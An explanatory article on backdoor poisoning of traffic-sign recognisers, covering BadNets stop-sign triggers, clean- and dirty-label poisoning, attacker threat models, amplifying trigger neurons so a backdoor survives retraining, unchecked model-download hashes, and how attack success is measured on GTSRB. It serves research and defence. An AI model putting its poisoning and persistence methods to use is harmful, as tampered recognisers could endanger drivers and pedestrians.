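# Backdoors in traffic-sign recognition triggered by stickers and painted shapes

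## How a car reads a traffic sign, and what a backdoor is

A backdoor in a traffic-sign recogniser is a behaviour that an attacker trains into the model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. When the trigger is present, the model outputs the sign the attacker chose. Otherwise, it identifies signs about as well as an honestly trained model, so its owner has no obvious reason to suspect a backdoor. In the usual example, from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2019), a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on a stop sign makes the tampered model classify it as a speed limit sign. The US standards institute NIST (2025) dates this work to 2017 and counts it as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

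### From camera frame to driver display

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes Edge-TSR, a complete sign recogniser that runs on a small Nvidia computer on a car's dashboard. A first network scans the whole camera frame and draws a box around anything that resembles a sign, without classifying it. This search takes a lot of computation, so Edge-TSR runs it only on every third frame. In between, a tracking program predicts where each box has moved and links successive views of the same sign. The software widens each box by 20% on every side, cuts out the region and resizes it to a fixed size. A second network, the sign classifier, then gives a probability for each of 41 sign classes, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label for that frame.

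A sign 200 metres away may fill only 10 by 10 pixels, according to Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*. Resizing such a small crop to the 224 by 224 pixels that many classifiers expect adds no detail. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a standard network, ResNet50, on a test set of 454 sign classes. It labelled 92.6% of all crops correctly, but only 87.7% of those smaller than 30 by 30 pixels. At 200 metres, a square sticker one fifth as wide as the sign would cover only about two by two pixels.

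Labels from single frames also flicker, because of glare, blur or a vehicle passing in front. Edge-TSR therefore keeps the last five classifier results for each tracked sign and takes the most frequent label. Once a label appears often enough and with enough confidence, the system locks it and replaces it only if the evidence for another class is sustained and clearly more confident. On video, this raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%.

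Voting helps against intermittent errors, but a sticker stays on the sign for the whole approach. If a trigger works in most frames, the vote will favour the wrong label and the lock will preserve it. Mishra and colleagues point out that a system that gives the same wrong label in every frame scores 100% on their measure of consistency. They also ran three published recognisers on the raw recordings behind a still-image benchmark, and detection scores fell by 20 to 30 percentage points. Still-image results, whether for backdoors or ordinary recognition, are therefore weak evidence of how a system will perform as a car drives past a real sign.

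Some systems find and name signs together. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (Rezaei, 2026) starts from a network that takes in the whole road scene and outputs boxes and class names in one pass. This kind of model is a sign detector, whereas a sign classifier receives one cropped sign and only names it. A detector can fail in more ways. For example, it can miss a sign altogether, or locate it correctly but give it the wrong name.

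Driver-assistance systems use the sign's name for a speed-limit warning on the display or for intelligent speed assistance. The more automated design of Lazar and colleagues at Qualcomm combines the camera with LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distance and reflected light. Further classifiers then estimate how much of each sign is blocked, whether its face is readable and whether it applies to the car's own path. The motion planner receives only relevant signs, which must be within 100 metres, or about 3.3 seconds away at 30 metres per second. These filters test visibility and relevance, so a plainly visible stop sign that the classifier has misnamed may well pass them.

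### How training plants a backdoor

A neural network is a long calculation with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights. To train one, a developer collects images with correct labels and lets a program adjust the weights, a little at a time, so that the network's answers move closer to the labels. A loss function measures the remaining distance. In the notation of Gu and colleagues, training looks for

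$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} L(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i)$$

where $x_i$ is one of $S$ training images, $z_i$ its label, $F_\Theta$ the network with weights $\Theta$, and $L$ the loss. The developer then checks accuracy on images held back from training.

This formula does not specify which part of an image should determine the label. If enough training images with a yellow square are labeled "speed limit", weights that respond to yellow squares reduce the loss, and training will tend to produce such weights. The check on held-back images does not reveal this, because those images contain no yellow squares.

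In the running example, the yellow square is the trigger and the speed limit is the target class, the sign the attacker wants the model to report. A poisoned image is a training image that the attacker has altered to link the two. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker adds the square to a photograph of a stop sign and changes the label to "speed limit". This teaches the link directly, but anyone who browses the speed-limit folder will find stop signs in it. In clean-label poisoning, every label stays correct. The attacker might, for instance, add the square only to pictures of speed-limit signs. NIST considers the clean-label attacker more realistic and notes that such attacks typically need more poisoned images.

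### Stickers that look alike on the street

A driver who sees something stuck on a stop sign cannot tell whether it is an attack or a prank. It could be any of three things, which differ in what someone had to control beforehand.

An adversarial sticker is a pattern that an attacker computes to fool an honestly trained model. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, built two ordinary sign classifiers of the crop, resize and classify type. They collected views of a stop sign from many distances and angles, then searched for one pattern that would push the classifier towards a chosen wrong class in every view. A mask confined the pattern to patches shaped like graffiti, and the search penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Black and white stickers alone produced the chosen wrong class in every laboratory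 image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car. The attacker doesn't need access to the training, but does need full access to the finished model, or a close copy of it, and a few minutes at the sign. The search also determines what the pattern looks like.

A backdoor trigger needs no such search, because the attacker picks the shape first and trains the model to respond to it. Gu and colleagues point out that this freedom could make the sticker less noticeable. But someone must tamper with the data or the model before the car gets it, and someone must later put the shape on the sign. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The second step takes no skill or intent, though, and a passer-by who left a yellow note on the sign would also set off the backdoor.

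Ordinary vandalism and dirt require no control over the recognition system. They only hide part of the sign, and a normal classifier can tolerate some of this. In *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, a 2022 study from Volkswagen and the Technical University of Munich, Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues trained 11 networks on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a set of about 50,000 cropped photographs in 43 classes. They pasted pictures of everyday stickers onto five kinds of sign and matched each sticker's brightness, contrast and motion blur to the photograph. Up to five randomly placed stickers, covering about 20% of the sign's surface, made little difference to accuracy.

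The most damaging method of deliberate placement tried each sticker in 100 random positions, kept the sticker and position that degraded the network's performance most, and then repeated the search for the next sticker. The team printed the chosen stickers, put them on real signs and filmed the signs from a car as it approached from 50 metres. They also recomputed the adversarial stickers of Eykholt and colleagues for the same test.

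| Sign | Accuracy with no sticker (%) | With adversarial stickers (%) | With everyday stickers in the worst places (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 97.85 | 29.22 | 0.71 |
| Yield | 100.00 | 67.12 | 2.59 |
| Stop | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| No entry | 99.64 | 71.95 | 5.15 |
| Children crossing | 100.00 | 1.13 | 0.70 |

The field figures average only two or three hand-picked networks per sign, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the pattern makes sense. A single digit separates a 30 km/h sign from a 20 or an 80, and one sticker can cover it, whereas a stop sign has four letters and an outline that no other class in GTSRB shares. Bayzidi and colleagues suspect that even the adversarial stickers, where they worked at all, worked mostly because of what they covered. This fits poorly with the earlier success against a stop sign, but the earlier study used different networks,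 which the Munich and Volkswagen team describes as very shallow.

An attacker needs some knowledge to cover the right spot on a sign, but not necessarily knowledge of the car's own model. The team positioned stickers to mislead one small network, ResNet18, and the same stickers lowered average accuracy across all 11 networks to about 30%.

The stop sign is therefore a convenient choice for backdoor research. Networks without a backdoor still recognise it under a good deal of clutter, so if one small square makes a network read it as a speed limit, occlusion is unlikely to be the reason. On a 30 km/h sign, however, a square over the 3 could cause a misreading simply by hiding the digit. An experimenter then has to show the same stickered sign to a network without a backdoor, and only a difference between the two networks' outputs counts as evidence of a backdoor.

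### Three ways into the training

An outside attacker can influence a model's training by supplying data, training the model for the developer, or publishing a trained model for others to build on. The table combines assumptions from Gu and colleagues, the survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020), and the defence paper *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026).

| The attacker is | Can alter | Cannot alter |
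|---|---|---|
| A supplier of training data | The images, and the labels if the buyer accepts them as supplied | The network's design, the loss function, the training settings, the finished weights |
| An outsourced trainer | The images, the labels, the training settings, the weights themselves | The network design the customer ordered, the customer's private test images |
| The publisher of a pre-trained model | Everything up to the download | Any training the user does afterwards, any processing of images on the user's side |

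An attacker who only supplies data has the least power and leaves the defender with the most. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, the defender runs the whole training process but does not know whether the data contain poison and has no extra images to compare them with. Sign datasets have many suppliers. Zhao and colleagues, for example, assembled more than a million images from published datasets and other public Internet sources. They report a manual review of all 454 categories, which is a coarser check than inspecting every image. NIST adds that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers use. If the buyer labels the images itself, the supplier loses control of the labels and can use only clean-label poisoning. The 2020 review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* accordingly places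 clean-label attacks under the data-supply route.

Gu and colleagues assume that an outsourced trainer has almost complete control over training and can add images, change the learning rate or even set weights by hand. The returned model must still have the architecture the customer specified and reach the agreed accuracy on test images the trainer does not have. Without a fixed architecture, the attacker could add a second network that detects yellow squares. But the customer may not check the architecture. NIST lists architectural backdoors, in which the attacker modifies the network's structure, and regards outsourced training as the setting where they apply. The customer never gets to clean the training data, so any defence has to work on the finished model.

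Few developers train a model from scratch. Zhao and colleagues, for example, started with weights that others had trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs, and continued the training on signs, which is called fine-tuning. An attacker who publishes a model for download has full control over it only until a user downloads it. The user may then replace the last layers, retrain the rest or switch to another country's signs, and a backdoor is useful to the attacker only if it survives these changes. If the model stays on the publisher's server and the user only sends it images, the backdoor does not have to survive retraining. *Backdoor Learning* notes that the user can then only process each image before sending it.

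*Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of AI practitioners, gives some idea of how common these openings are. Of its participants, 48.1% fine-tuned third-party models and only 24.3% said they used none. The paper estimates that an attack altering 5% of the training data might affect 20.4% of the participants' models. The participants were AI practitioners in general, and carmakers may well be stricter about their suppliers. NIST judges poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. The documented cases it describes involve a Microsoft chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and a malware-scanning service, and none concerns road signs.

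## How training ties a sticker to the wrong sign

An attacker who plants a backdoor by dirty-label poisoning only has to supply the altered and relabelled pictures. An ordinary training program then teaches the model to associate the shape with the wrong sign.

### Drawing the square

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, wrote the drawing step as a formula that covers most stickers:

$$x' = (1 - m) * x + m * t$$

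Here $x$ is the original photograph, $t$ is a pattern image of the same size, and $m$ is a mask with one number for each pixel. The software applies the formula pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 0, the photograph is unchanged, and where the mask is 1, the pattern replaces the photograph. Values in between mix the two, like a half-transparent sticker. The mask sets the trigger's shape, size and position, and the pattern sets its colour. For a yellow square 6 pixels wide on a crop of 32 by 32 pixels, the mask contains 36 ones and 988 zeros.

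Gu and colleagues kept the original photographs in the training set and added altered copies of the ones they picked. The same stop sign can then appear twice, once without a square and labelled "stop", and once with a square and labelled "speed limit". Because the two pictures differ only in the square, a network can fit both labels only by responding to the square.

### Why the loss favours a backdoor

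As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, a developer with poisoned data minimises the same loss as for an honest model, and it helps to write that loss as two sums:

$$\sum_{\text{clean}} L(F_\Theta(x_i), z_i) \; + \; \sum_{\text{poisoned}} L(F_\Theta(x'_j), z^*)$$

The first sum runs over the untouched images with their correct labels $z_i$, and the second over the poisoned images, all labelled with the target class $z^*$. The developer never sees this split because the training program adds up the loss over every image in the folder.

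To see which model training favors, suppose the training set has 100 images: 45 clean stop signs, 45 clean speed-limit signs, and 10 stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit". The loss for each image is the cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the image's training label. Each model below assigns 99% probability to its answer and 1% to the other class, so the loss is about 0.01 when the answer matches the label and about 4.6 when it does not.

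| What the model does | Loss on 90 clean images | Loss on 10 poisoned images | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the sign and ignores the square | 0.9 | 46.1 | 47.0 |
| Always answers "speed limit" | 207.7 | 0.1 | 207.8 |
| Answers "speed limit" if there is a square, otherwise reads the sign | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The backdoored model has by far the lowest total training error. The model the developer wants, which reads every sign correctly, has a higher error because a tenth of the training images are mislabeled and its correct answers on them count as mistakes.

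A low total only means that the backdoored model fits the data best. Training still has to find that model's weights, and it can fail if there are too few poisoned images to influence the updates much. In some of their early experiments on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and the number of images per update before training settled. Only an attacker who controls the training, such as an outsourced trainer, can make these changes, so they aren't available to someone who just uploads a dataset.

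### Why a fixed shape is easy to learn

Stop signs appear in photographs at many sizes and angles, in sun and rain, and sometimes half hidden by a branch, so a network has to learn what all these pictures have in common. A drawn yellow square looks much the same in every poisoned image, so one simple rule covers all the poisoned images.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the whole training set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, and tracked the loss on clean and poisoned images separately. For all nine kinds of backdoor they tested, the loss on the poisoned images fell much faster than on the clean ones during the first few passes through the data. For six of the nine, it was almost zero after two passes.

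*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, offers a reason why training ties a trigger to the wrong class. Each training image pushes the model's weights in some direction, and the paper compared the pushes from poisoned and clean images, using a trigger blended faintly over the whole picture. The poisoned images pushed harder and in more similar directions, especially early in training. This makes sense, since every poisoned image pushes towards one class while the clean images push towards ten. When only 0.1% of the training set was poisoned, each poisoned image still pushed hard, but they were too few to dominate the updates.

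One exception relevant to stickers is the small patch in the style of Gu and colleagues. *BackdoorBench* found that with such patches, the loss on poisoned images sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, although the backdoor worked well by the end of training. It suggests that the reason is data augmentation, which commonly means altering training pictures at random, for instance by cropping them, so that the network sees more variety. A tiny patch may not survive that intact. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, the small patch was among the triggers that the network learned quickly, but they had switched augmentation off because it hinders backdoors, so the two results are compatible.

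Signs in road scenes vary in size and angle even without augmentation, so a square drawn to scale on a sign varies too. Models learn the backdoor very quickly on CIFAR-10, but I would not expect a road-scene detector to learn it as quickly. Slower learning would not protect the detector if it still learned the backdoor by the end of training.

### Why clean tests miss it

Wang and colleagues picture a classifier as a space divided into regions, one for each class. In a model without a backdoor, an image of a stop sign has to change a lot to cross into the speed-limit region. A backdoor adds a dimension that measures how much of the trigger is in the image, and a small change along that dimension moves an image from any affected region into the target class.

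Ordinary test photographs all have a value of about zero along this extra dimension, so adding more of them would not reveal the backdoor. A tester could look for it by drawing coloured shapes on signs, but would have to guess one close to the trigger.

Accuracy on the training set doesn't expose a backdoor either. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) notes that a backdoored model has low error on both the corrupted training data and new clean data. In the invented example above, the backdoored model would score 100% on the training set, while a model that ignores the sticker would score 90%.

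### BadNets, from digits to stop signs

Gu and colleagues first tried the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The trigger was a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They trained a separate network for each of the 90 ways to mislabel one digit as another. In the journal version of the paper, they report that with the single pixel, error on clean digits stayed between 0.45% and 0.67%, against 0.5% for a network trained without the backdoor. At most 0.09% of triggered digits did not get the chosen wrong label.

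Road signs are harder because the trigger no longer has a fixed place in the picture. Gu and colleagues used a U.S. dataset of 8,612 images, with a box marked around each sign, and grouped the signs into three broad classes: stop, speed limit and warning. Their sign detector, Faster R-CNN, has one part that extracts visual features, another that proposes boxes and a third that classifies what is in each box.

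The researchers tried three triggers: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. Each was about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. The software used the boxes marked around the signs to set the trigger's position and size. The boxes did not record the sign's angle, so the drawn sticker did not tilt with the sign.

For the main attack, the poisoned images were stop signs relabelled as speed limits. The table gives the results in per cent.

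| Test | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop signs named correctly | 89.7 | 87.8 | 88.4 | 89.9 |
| Clean speed-limit signs named correctly | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Clean warning signs named correctly | 91.0 | 93.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
| Average clean accuracy | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Triggered stop signs named as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

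All three triggers worked on more than 90% of stop signs, and average accuracy on clean signs changed by less than three points. But accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell in every backdoored network, by 12 points with the bomb trigger. A customer who checked each class separately and knew what accuracy to expect from a model without a backdoor might have become suspicious.

That weakness did not recur in a rerun described in the notes that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg supply with their code. The rerun used a slightly different implementation and a different split between training and test images. The three backdoored networks correctly classified 82.1% to 84.1% of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 83.3% for the network without a backdoor. The triggers still caused the backdoored networks to misread 90.9%, 91.9% and 92.1% of stop signs as speed limits. The notes also include the missing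 control, in which the network without a backdoor made that mistake on fewer than 1.5% of the stop signs with triggers. The training therefore caused the misreadings, not the sticker covering part of the sign.

A second version of the attack gave triggered signs of all three classes a random wrong label. In this test, the yellow square lowered accuracy from 90.0% to 82.0% even in the network without a backdoor. The backdoored network scored 86.4% on clean signs and 1.3% on triggered ones. Random guessing among three classes would be right about a third of the time, so to score 1.3% the network must still identify the sign's true class and output a different one.

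All of these triggers were digital. For a physical test, Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored network labelled the sign as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This is good evidence that a network trained only on drawn squares can respond to a real one. But the test used one photograph of one sign, and the 95% is the network's own score for that photograph. It doesn't measure how often the trick would work from a moving car.

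### Retraining for Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues then asked whether the backdoor would survive if someone downloaded the U.S. network and adapted it to Swedish signs. They modelled a common approach, in which the user freezes the convolutional layers, which pick out visual features such as edges and shapes, and replaces the three fully connected layers at the end, which turn features into class names. The user then trains the new layers from scratch on trigger-free Swedish images in five categories.

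The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger, a drop of 13.3 points. A Swedish network built from a U.S. model without the backdoor went from 72.7% to 70.2%, so about 11 points of the drop are due to the backdoor. The effect varied by sign type. On mandatory signs, the trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 22 points and the other network's by 5. On warning signs, it lowered them by 23 and 17 points, so most of the backdoored network's loss there would have happened without the backdoor.

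This result is much weaker than the one on U.S. stop signs. The trigger made the Swedish network less accurate but no longer made it output a sign the attacker had chosen.

This happened because the user kept the layers that detect the trigger but replaced the layers that turned its signal into a wrong label. In the last convolutional layer of the U.S. network, Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons, the network's small computing units, that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons remained in the Swedish network and still responded to the trigger. Clean Swedish signs barely activate them, so the new training has little information about how to set the weights that lead out of them. When a trigger does appear, they probably send something close to noise into the new layers.

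If this explanation is right, a stronger signal from the trigger neurons should do more damage. Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights and biases feeding those neurons by a factor $k$ before handing over the U.S. network, and the damage increased.

| Factor $k$ | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs (%) | Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 |
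| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 |

The 25% drop given in the paper's abstract for the Swedish network requires the amplification, though readers could easily mistake it for the effect of the plain backdoor. The figure matches $k = 20$ if you compare 45.1% with the honest network's 70.2% on the same triggered signs. The paper reports a 3% loss in clean accuracy, but its published numbers give a loss of 4.4 points against the honest Swedish network and 6.6 against the unamplified one. Beyond $k = 50$, the gap hardly grows while clean accuracy keeps falling, so the trigger neurons can't be completely inactive on clean signs.

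Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, concluded that an ordinary backdoor is tied too closely to the final layer, which users replace. Their "latent" backdoor instead ties the trigger to the internal features of the target class, in a layer that the user is likely to leave frozen. The target class need not be among the published model's outputs. If the user later adds that class, normal retraining connects the features to the label and completes the backdoor. The attack depends on the user freezing the expected layers.

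The attack matters only if someone downloads the tampered model. In 2019, Gu and colleagues found weak checks against tampering at two popular sources of models. Of 27 model pages linked from the Caffe Model Zoo, 20 listed no cryptographic hash, which lets users confirm that a file is unaltered. The Keras library did list hashes, but a bug stopped its download function from checking them. When the team replaced a hash with zeros, the model still loaded. They reported the bug to the developers.

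### Where the backdoor sits in the network

In the digit networks, Gu and colleagues could see the backdoor in the first layer, where some filters had specialised in the trigger's pixels. The sign networks had no such filters. The team suspects this is because signs and the triggers on them appear at many sizes and angles, so the network has to build its trigger detector from simpler features over successive layers. That would explain why the three groups of trigger neurons appeared only in the last convolutional layer.

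In the amplification experiment, changing the neurons that are active alongside a trigger changed the outcome. This is better evidence that they cause the wrong label than the correlation alone, which does not prove it. The experiment also suggests removing those neurons to repair the model, although this works only if the backdoor is confined to neurons that the normal task does not need.

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the picture into small tiles and keep a long list of numbers for each. They also keep one extra list that combines information about the whole picture and determines the final label. Each layer reads these lists and adds to the numbers in them. A feature often corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular combination of many numbers, so there may be no single neuron that represents it.

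Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for the direction that stands for the trigger. They took pairs of images, identical except that one had the trigger, recorded the numbers inside the network for both, and averaged the differences:

$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h(x'_i) - h(x_i)\right)$$

Here $h$ is the activations at a chosen layer and $N$ is the number of pairs. The effects of other things in the picture, such as a dog or a lorry, cancel out, leaving only what the trigger adds.

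They then tested whether this direction actually controls the backdoor. Adding it to the internal numbers of clean images, with no trigger in sight, sent 93.7% of them to the target class on average. Subtracting it from triggered images restored the correct label in 53.8% of cases. For a more permanent change, they edited the weights that write into the lists:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{T}W$$

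With $\hat{r}$ scaled to length one, this removes only the component of each layer's output along the trigger direction. Across 33 backdoored models, the average attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered images classified as the target class, fell from 97.7% to 6.7%. Clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The edit clearly failed only on one of the three datasets, for a trigger blended over the whole image.

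A small patch is the most sticker-like of these triggers. In one model with a patch trigger, trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, the edit reduced the ASR from 78.7% to zero. The model then classified 80.7% of the patched images correctly, close to its 81.8% on clean ones. Karayalçin and colleagues also found that information about a patch stays with the tiles it covers until fairly late in the network, whereas information about a faint trigger spread over the picture reaches the list for the whole picture in earlier layers. Their explanation is that each tile contains enough of a spread-out trigger to reveal it, while a patch has to be detected in a particular place.

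None of these models was trained on road signs, and the method starts from pairs of images with and without the trigger. A developer who has just downloaded a sign recogniser does not have such pairs, and Karayalçin and colleagues do not present the edit as a defence. Even knowing the trigger may not be enough. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) found that in convolutional networks, patterns quite unlike the original trigger can shift the network's internal representation of an image in the same direction and set off the same backdoor.

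## How sign backdoors are measured on GTSRB and other datasets

Gu and colleagues tested their backdoor on U.S. signs sorted into only three broad classes. Many later experiments use GTSRB, whose 43 classes distinguish speed limits such as 30, 50 and 100 km/h. Its training and test images are fixed, so results from different papers are comparable if the papers count successes in the same way.

### From road video to 43 classes

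*The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2011) describes about ten hours of video filmed from a car on several types of German road. The team filmed in March, October and November 2010, only in daylight, at 25 frames per second. The camera captured the same sign many times as the car passed, so each physical sign yielded a series of images, called a track. A track could have about 5 to 250 images, depending largely on the car's speed.

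Consecutive frames from a slow drive are nearly identical, so the team kept 30 evenly spaced frames from each track. It discarded tracks with fewer than 30 frames and classes with fewer than nine tracks. According to the later paper *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012), this reduced the dataset from 144,769 labelled images in 70 classes to 51,840 images in 43 classes. The remaining images show just over 1,700 physical signs, with one track per sign.

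The 30 frames of a track differ somewhat because the sign is small and lacks detail at a distance, close views are often blurred by motion, and the light may change as the car approaches. The crops range from 15 by 15 to 222 by 193 pixels and include a margin of about 10% around the sign. Experimenters resize all the crops before training, often to 32 by 32 pixels.

The classes vary widely in size. Speed-limit signs account for a third of all images, while a class needed only nine tracks, or 270 images, to be included. A class of that size makes up about 0.5% of the dataset, so a network could misread every sign in it and lose only about half a percentage point of overall accuracy. A backdoor that damages one rare class can therefore easily escape notice unless the experimenter reports accuracy for each class.

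### Why a track has to stay in one piece

GTSRB has a fixed split of 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images, according to *Bridging the Gap between Real and Synthetic Traffic Sign Repositories* (Lopes da Silva and Fernandes, 2022). These add up to one image fewer than the total in the 2012 paper. At 30 frames per track, the test images show only about 420 physical signs. Stallkamp and colleagues put all the images of a sign in the same set because the training and test sets would otherwise not be statistically independent.

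Developers usually set aside part of the training images as a validation set, which they use to compare settings or decide when to stop training. If a program picks 20% of the images at random, about six frames of each sign go into the validation set and the other 24 stay in training. The network can then recognise a validation image by the tree behind the sign or a scratch on its face. Validation accuracy comes out too high, and the developer may choose a network that has memorised individual signs over one that classifies new ones better. To avoid this, the program has to pick whole tracks, so that all frames of a sign go into the same set.

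A random split can put closely related images in both the training set and the held-out set. Stallkamp and colleagues noted that an earlier study of about 36,000 Spanish sign images had split them at random and preserved only the class proportions, so it was unclear whether its test set was independent. *The Image Scaling Attack*, by Reif, Stolz and colleagues, studied triggers hidden in high-resolution training images. It made many rotated, sheared and cropped copies of each GTSRB photograph and then drew a random 20% for validation, so copies of the same photograph could end up in both sets. The published results come from the separate official test set, so this leak does not inflate them directly.

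Tracks also make the poisoning rate harder to interpret. Suppose software adds a trigger to 10% of the training images at random. The chance that none of a sign's 30 frames gets the trigger is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, so the trigger appears on about 96% of the physical signs. A supplier who contributed a tenth of the recordings could poison the same number of images, but they would show only a tenth of the signs. The trigger would appear against far fewer backgrounds and in less varied light. Random poisoning may therefore overstate what such a supplier could achieve.

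### Two runs through the test set

To test a backdoor, an experimenter chooses a trigger, a target class and a poisoning rate, poisons the training images and trains a network on them. The experimenter then runs the test set through the network twice, first unaltered and then with the trigger drawn on the signs.

The first run gives the clean accuracy. Let $f$ be the network, $x_i$ one of $n$ test images and $y_i$ its correct class. Then

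$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}}{n}$$

where $\#$ means "the number of". The second run gives the attack success rate. With $T(x_i)$ for the image after the trigger has gone on and $t$ for the target class,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq t \text{ and } f(T(x_i)) = t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq t\}}$$

The condition $y_i \neq t$ excludes signs that already belong to the target class. Some attacks need a narrower count. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Detection* (2020), for example, describes a GTSRB backdoor in which a yellow square makes the model classify signs that call for caution, such as stop and yield, as 120 km/h limits. The ASR of that attack should cover only signs that call for caution. The effect on other signs is worth reporting separately.

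A network trained without a backdoor should go through the same two runs as a control, because a trigger can lower accuracy by itself. In Reif and colleagues' tests, such a network labelled 97.14% of clean test images correctly but only 89.65% of those with a yellow trigger, a drop of 7.5 points.

ASR alone also misses some of the harm because it doesn't count triggered signs that receive a wrong label other than the attacker's. A car that reads a stop sign as "no overtaking" instead of the intended speed limit has still missed the stop sign. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, note that a network with an ASR of 0 may still have an accuracy of 0, since it could mislabel every sign this way. In the weakest clean-label attack of Reif and colleagues, 62.92% of triggered images kept their correct label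 and the network assigned 22.85% to the target class, so roughly 18% must have received some third label.

For attacks without a target class, *Fine-Pruning* (2018), a paper on repairing backdoored networks, uses a different formula under the same name:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{untargeted}} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{triggered}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here each $A$ is the network's accuracy on that kind of image. The random-label attack of Gu and colleagues, with 86.4% accuracy on clean signs and 1.3% on triggered ones, scores 98.5%. But their network without a backdoor, whose accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0% when the square was present, would still score 8.9%, so the two kinds of ASR don't belong in the same table column.

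The poisoning rate can also be confusing, because papers calculate it differently. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, defines it as the number of altered images divided by the size of the whole training set. Papers on clean-label attacks, in which the attacker alters only images of the target class, may instead give the share of that class that was altered, as Reif and colleagues do. Their target class makes up 3.30% of the training data, so "5% poisoned" means about 0.17% of the whole set. For their dirty-label attack, 5% means 5% of the whole set, which is about 30 times as many images.

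### The signs that were right all along

Reif and colleagues used the 100 km/h limit as their target class, which makes up 3.56% of the test set, or about 450 of the 12,630 images. They added the trigger to every test image and reported the share that the network then labelled as 100 km/h. But some of those images already showed 100 km/h signs, and labelling them correctly is not evidence that the trigger works.

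Their results allow a correction, if one assumes that the network still read all 450 of those signs correctly.

| Step | Weakest clean-label attack | Dirty-label attack at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Reported success rate | 22.85% | 99.03% |
| Test images labelled "100 km/h", out of 12,630 | 2,886 | 12,507 |
| The same without the 450 real 100 km/h signs | 2,436 | 12,057 |
| Share of the other 12,180 images | 20.0% | 98.99% |

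The weak attack loses almost three points and the strong one 0.04. If $p$ is the target class's share of the test set, the reported figure is too high by

$$p \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

which shrinks to nothing as the attack approaches complete success. The distortion therefore matters only for weak attacks, or for comparing a defended network with one that never had a backdoor. Under this way of counting, the honest network scored 3.31%, which Reif and colleagues rightly put down to the real 100 km/h signs. In a dataset with three equally large classes, the same mistake would give a perfect honest network an ASR of 33%.

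In their review, Abad and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as the number of backdoor activations divided by the number of triggered inputs. This definition doesn't specify whether images already in the target class count, so a reader who sees a low ASR in a paper on defences has to check whether that paper included them.

### What a good score leaves open

An attack success rate (ASR) of 99% on GTSRB shows that a network can learn the trigger and respond to it on signs that were not in its training data. The test leaves out several factors that matter on a road.

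Each GTSRB image is a crop around a sign that a person has already found and marked, so the dataset can't test whether a detector would find the sign. The institute behind GTSRB later published 900 full road images for that task, *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*. Measuring backdoors in detectors also requires other datasets and metrics, such as the true detection rate.

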